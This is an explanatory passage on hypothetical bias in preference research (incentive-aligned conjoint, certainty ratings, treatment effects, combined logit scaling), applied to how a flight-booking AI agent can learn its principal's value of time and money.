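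Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, compared this remedy with adaptive questions and tested the two together. The standard version was a fixed series of choice tasks. In the adaptive version, people first built their ideal product from features with prices attached. They then said whether they would consider various similar products, and named features they required or couldn't accept. Finally, the products they would consider competed in a knockout tournament. In most of the experiments, the incentive-aligned adaptive version gave some or all participants a chance to receive the winning product.

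After the interview, everyone made further choices that could earn them a real product. The table shows how often the researchers predicted those choices correctly.

| Product | Standard, hypothetical | Standard, real | Adaptive, hypothetical | Adaptive, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza menus | Not tested | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| PlayStation bundles | Not tested | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Food processors (average of three tests) | 23% | 32% | 38% | 46% |
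| Fitness trackers | Not tested | Not tested | 36% | 45% |

The combination did best in every experiment. Each remedy also helped on its own, and across the experiments there was no significant difference between real standard tasks and hypothetical adaptive ones. The incentives didn't have to be large. Everyone in the pizza study received a meal voucher, but participants in the fitness-tracker study had only a 1% chance of winning anything.

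The adaptive interviews took much longer than the standard ones, and combining them with incentives took longest. In the fitness-tracker study, the researchers discarded interviews of less than eight minutes as implausibly fast. Incentives alone added only about 5% to the time per task. Giving the answers real consequences is therefore more practical for an agent that can ask two to six questions, though the agent can also borrow parts of the adaptive interview. For example, it can ask "Is there anything you would rule out?", a single question that can remove many flights from consideration.

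Incentives did much less to correct estimates of the total amount people would pay. In the food-processor study, the average estimate from standard tasks was €370 when choices were hypothetical and €357 when they were real. The adaptive interviews gave €193 for hypothetical choices and €169 for real ones. These interviews also presented prices differently, by adding up the prices of the features, which the researchers suspect explains some of the gap between the two formats. The study didn't observe each person's true maximum, so the lowest estimate isn't necessarily the most accurate. But the results show that making choices real won't correct every error caused by the question format.

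Three eye-tracking experiments varied the chance that a choice would be carried out, from zero to certainty. As the chance rose, people looked at the information more carefully and completely, became more sensitive to price and were less drawn to novelty. Starting the questionnaire with a choice that was likely to be carried out also made people pay more attention to later questions. An agent with one real booking to settle and two hypothetical questions to ask should therefore start with the booking.

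### Warnings, certainty ratings and consequences

When researchers can't carry out people's choices, they try other remedies. One is to warn people before they answer that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, using a script known as cheap talk. Another is to ask people afterwards how certain they are and count a yes only if they are confident. An agent could follow "Would you pay $300 to save five hours?" with "How sure are you, from 0 to 10?"

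Nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues collected reported results both with and without a correction of this kind. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.66 without the correction and 1.18 with it. Haghani and colleagues also conclude that such methods generally reduce the bias, though some work better than others. The warning in the orange experiment didn't lower the value people placed on carbon, but there was no measurable bias to remove. If a principal already answers realistically, a strong warning could push their answers too low.

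A certainty rating has an advantage over a warning because it doesn't change the original answer. The agent still has to learn what its principal means by a 7. If the principal later makes most of the purchases they rated 8 or higher but few of those they rated lower, the agent can use 8 as its threshold.

The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argue that people have a reason to take a question seriously if they believe the answer could affect something they care about, even if they won't have to pay immediately. They call such questions consequential, and they reject a simple division into hypothetical and real questions. An agent's question "Should I look for faster flights from now on, even if they cost $200 more?" is consequential for a principal who knows the agent will follow the answer.

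But even when an answer has consequences, a principal can gain by giving a misleading one. A principal might refuse a fair price for a faster flight, hoping the agent will find a better deal. The agent can remove that incentive by stating what will happen: "These are the two best flights I found. I'll book the one you choose." Even then, a principal who knows that the agent learns from every answer might choose the cheaper flight to teach it to be frugal.

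### When hypothetical answers do just as well

Giving answers real consequences doesn't always make them better predictors of choice. In *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) asked people to evaluate snacks in one of three ways, then had them choose between pairs of the same snacks. One group rated how much they would like to eat each snack, and nothing depended on their ratings. A second group used the same scale but might receive whichever of two random snacks they had rated higher. The third group stated the most they would pay for each snack, under rules that made it best to answer truthfully.

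In both experiments, the ratings without consequences predicted choices as well as the ratings with consequences did, and better than the stated amounts did. Hascher and colleagues note that the payment rules can confuse people, and that some may report what a snack usually costs instead of what it is worth to them. People may also like a snack but not want to spend money on it.

The result fits the distinction between totals and comparisons, because the ratings were used to predict only which of two snacks a person would pick, not whether they would buy either one. Snacks are also cheap, familiar and easy to rate. Each group had about 60 to 70 people. The researchers planned for enough people to detect a difference of about four percentage points, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit of incentives. An agent can reasonably rely on an ordinary question for a lunch order, but the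 result is weaker evidence about a $600 fare.

Another objection applies even when researchers find no bias. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) argues that equal averages in hypothetical and real choices don't prove equal treatment effects. A treatment effect is the change that something causes in people's choices, such as the effect of free cancellation on their willingness to book a fare.

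| | Accept without free cancellation | Accept with free cancellation | Average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choices | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
| Real choices | 48% | 52% | 50% | 4 points |

The averages are the same, but the hypothetical choices exaggerate the effect fivefold. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the biases in the average and in the effect sometimes had opposite signs. The orange experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it compared how strongly choices responded to carbon, but it doesn't show how people would respond to other attributes.

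Hypothetical bias can also distort measurements of how preferences change. Comparing answers to the same hypothetical question in March and September removes the bias only if it is the same both times. A new parent who is tired of travelling might exaggerate more in September than in March, and part of the measured change would then come from the added exaggeration.

### How an agent can make its questions real

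Survey teams often can't carry out people's choices. The product may not exist yet, a car costs too much to give away, and the law restricts prescription drugs. A booking agent has to buy a ticket anyway, so it can ask about two flights that are on sale and book the one the principal picks. The answer is then certain to determine the purchase, and carrying it out costs nothing beyond the price of the trip.

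This limits which questions the agent can ask. The most informative question might be about saving five hours for $300 when the only faster flight costs $450 more. The agent can still ask about $300 in a way that could affect a booking, such as "If a flight that saves five hours appears for $300 extra before Friday, should I book it?" This resembles the random draw in a survey, except that the fares available determine which answer counts. The agent must intend to act on the answer. Inventing an available fare to make a question seem real would deceive the principal, who might take later questions less seriously after finding out.

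If the agent acts on an answer immediately, it also acts on any mistake in that answer. If the principal misreports a preference 15% of the time, the agent could buy an unwanted ticket after roughly one question in seven. A fare that can be cancelled within a day limits the damage, and a cancellation gives the agent more information. But if cancelling is too easy, the principal may say yes to everything and decide later, which makes the first answer almost hypothetical again.

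Real consequences also don't guarantee attention, as the testers who approved dangerous commands showed.

Some decisions are too rare, irreversible or harmful to use as questions. An agent can't strand its principal overnight to learn how much they would pay to avoid it. It also shouldn't cancel a family holiday as a test, or wait for a medical emergency abroad to find out which hospital the principal would choose. For such decisions it has to rely on hypothetical answers, and it can reduce the risk in several ways:

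- Ask for a choice between outcomes instead of a maximum price.
- Ask how certain the principal is, and keep a wide prior after an uncertain answer.
- Look for related real choices, such as whether the principal usually pays for refundable tickets.
- Prefer an action that the principal can reverse, and ask again before taking one they can't.

### Combining answers with bookings

Well-designed hypothetical questions can separate the weight the principal puts on time from the weight put on money. Real bookings alone may not do this, because fast flights tend to be expensive, but they show whether the principal actually spends the money. Haghani and colleagues list using real choices in estimation among the remedies for hypothetical bias.

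The agent can't simply put both kinds of choice into one logit model, because they usually have different amounts of random error. A question shows two flights in a tidy table, while a real booking also depends on seat maps, meeting times and other details that the model leaves out. The scale parameter µ is therefore usually larger for answers to questions. The agent can set the scale of bookings to 1 and estimate a separate µ for answers:

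P(booking) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵀx))

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−µβᵀx)).

Here β contains the weights and x is the difference between the chosen and rejected options. The agent finds the β and µ that make the recorded bookings and answers jointly most probable. If some questions include "neither", the model must also include two constants for booking at all, one for real choices and one for hypothetical ones. The difference between them measures the tendency to say yes too often in hypothetical answers, like the extra 1.0 in the weekend-trip example.

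The table shows what can go wrong without a separate scale. It gives the weights that an agent would estimate from each source alone.

| Source | Weight per $100 | Weight per hour | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past bookings | −1.0 | −0.4 | $40 |
| New answers, first case | −2.0 | −0.8 | $40 |
| New answers, second case | −2.0 | −1.6 | $80 |

In the first case, both weights have doubled, so µ = 2 explains the whole difference and there is no sign of drift. An agent that compared only the time weights would see a doubling, just as it would for a new parent. In the second case, no single value of µ can match both weights, because the value of an hour has changed as well.

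If a principal's new hypothetical answers differ from their old bookings, the gap could come from drift or hypothetical bias. The agent needs either a new booking or some old answers to tell which. Suppose that last year the principal's answers implied a value of $30 an hour while their bookings implied $40, so the answers understated the real value by a quarter. If this year's answers imply $60, the agent can estimate a real value of $60 / 0.75 = $80. Comparing the uncorrected $60 with last year's $40 would underestimate the change. The correction assumes that the principal still understates by the same proportion, which the agent can check against the next few bookings.

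The agent should use the scale of real bookings to predict real bookings. If one flight has a utility advantage of 1, the principal will book it 73% of the time (µ = 1). With the scale of the answers in the table, µ = 2, the agent would overestimate this at 88%. A large µ also shows only that the answers are consistent with each other, not that they match what the principal books. For example, a principal might always claim to prefer low-emission flights but never book one.

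The agent should count a booking as a real choice only when the principal chose from options they had seen, or reviewed the agent's choice and could easily have changed it. If the agent picked a flight using its own model and the principal never looked at the alternatives, the booking mostly reflects the agent's beliefs, and learning from it would make those beliefs seem better supported than they are. The agent should also record the options the principal rejected, because it can't calculate x without them.

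One principal makes too few bookings to estimate µ and the constants precisely, so the agent should start from a prior based on other principals who have both answered the questions and made bookings.
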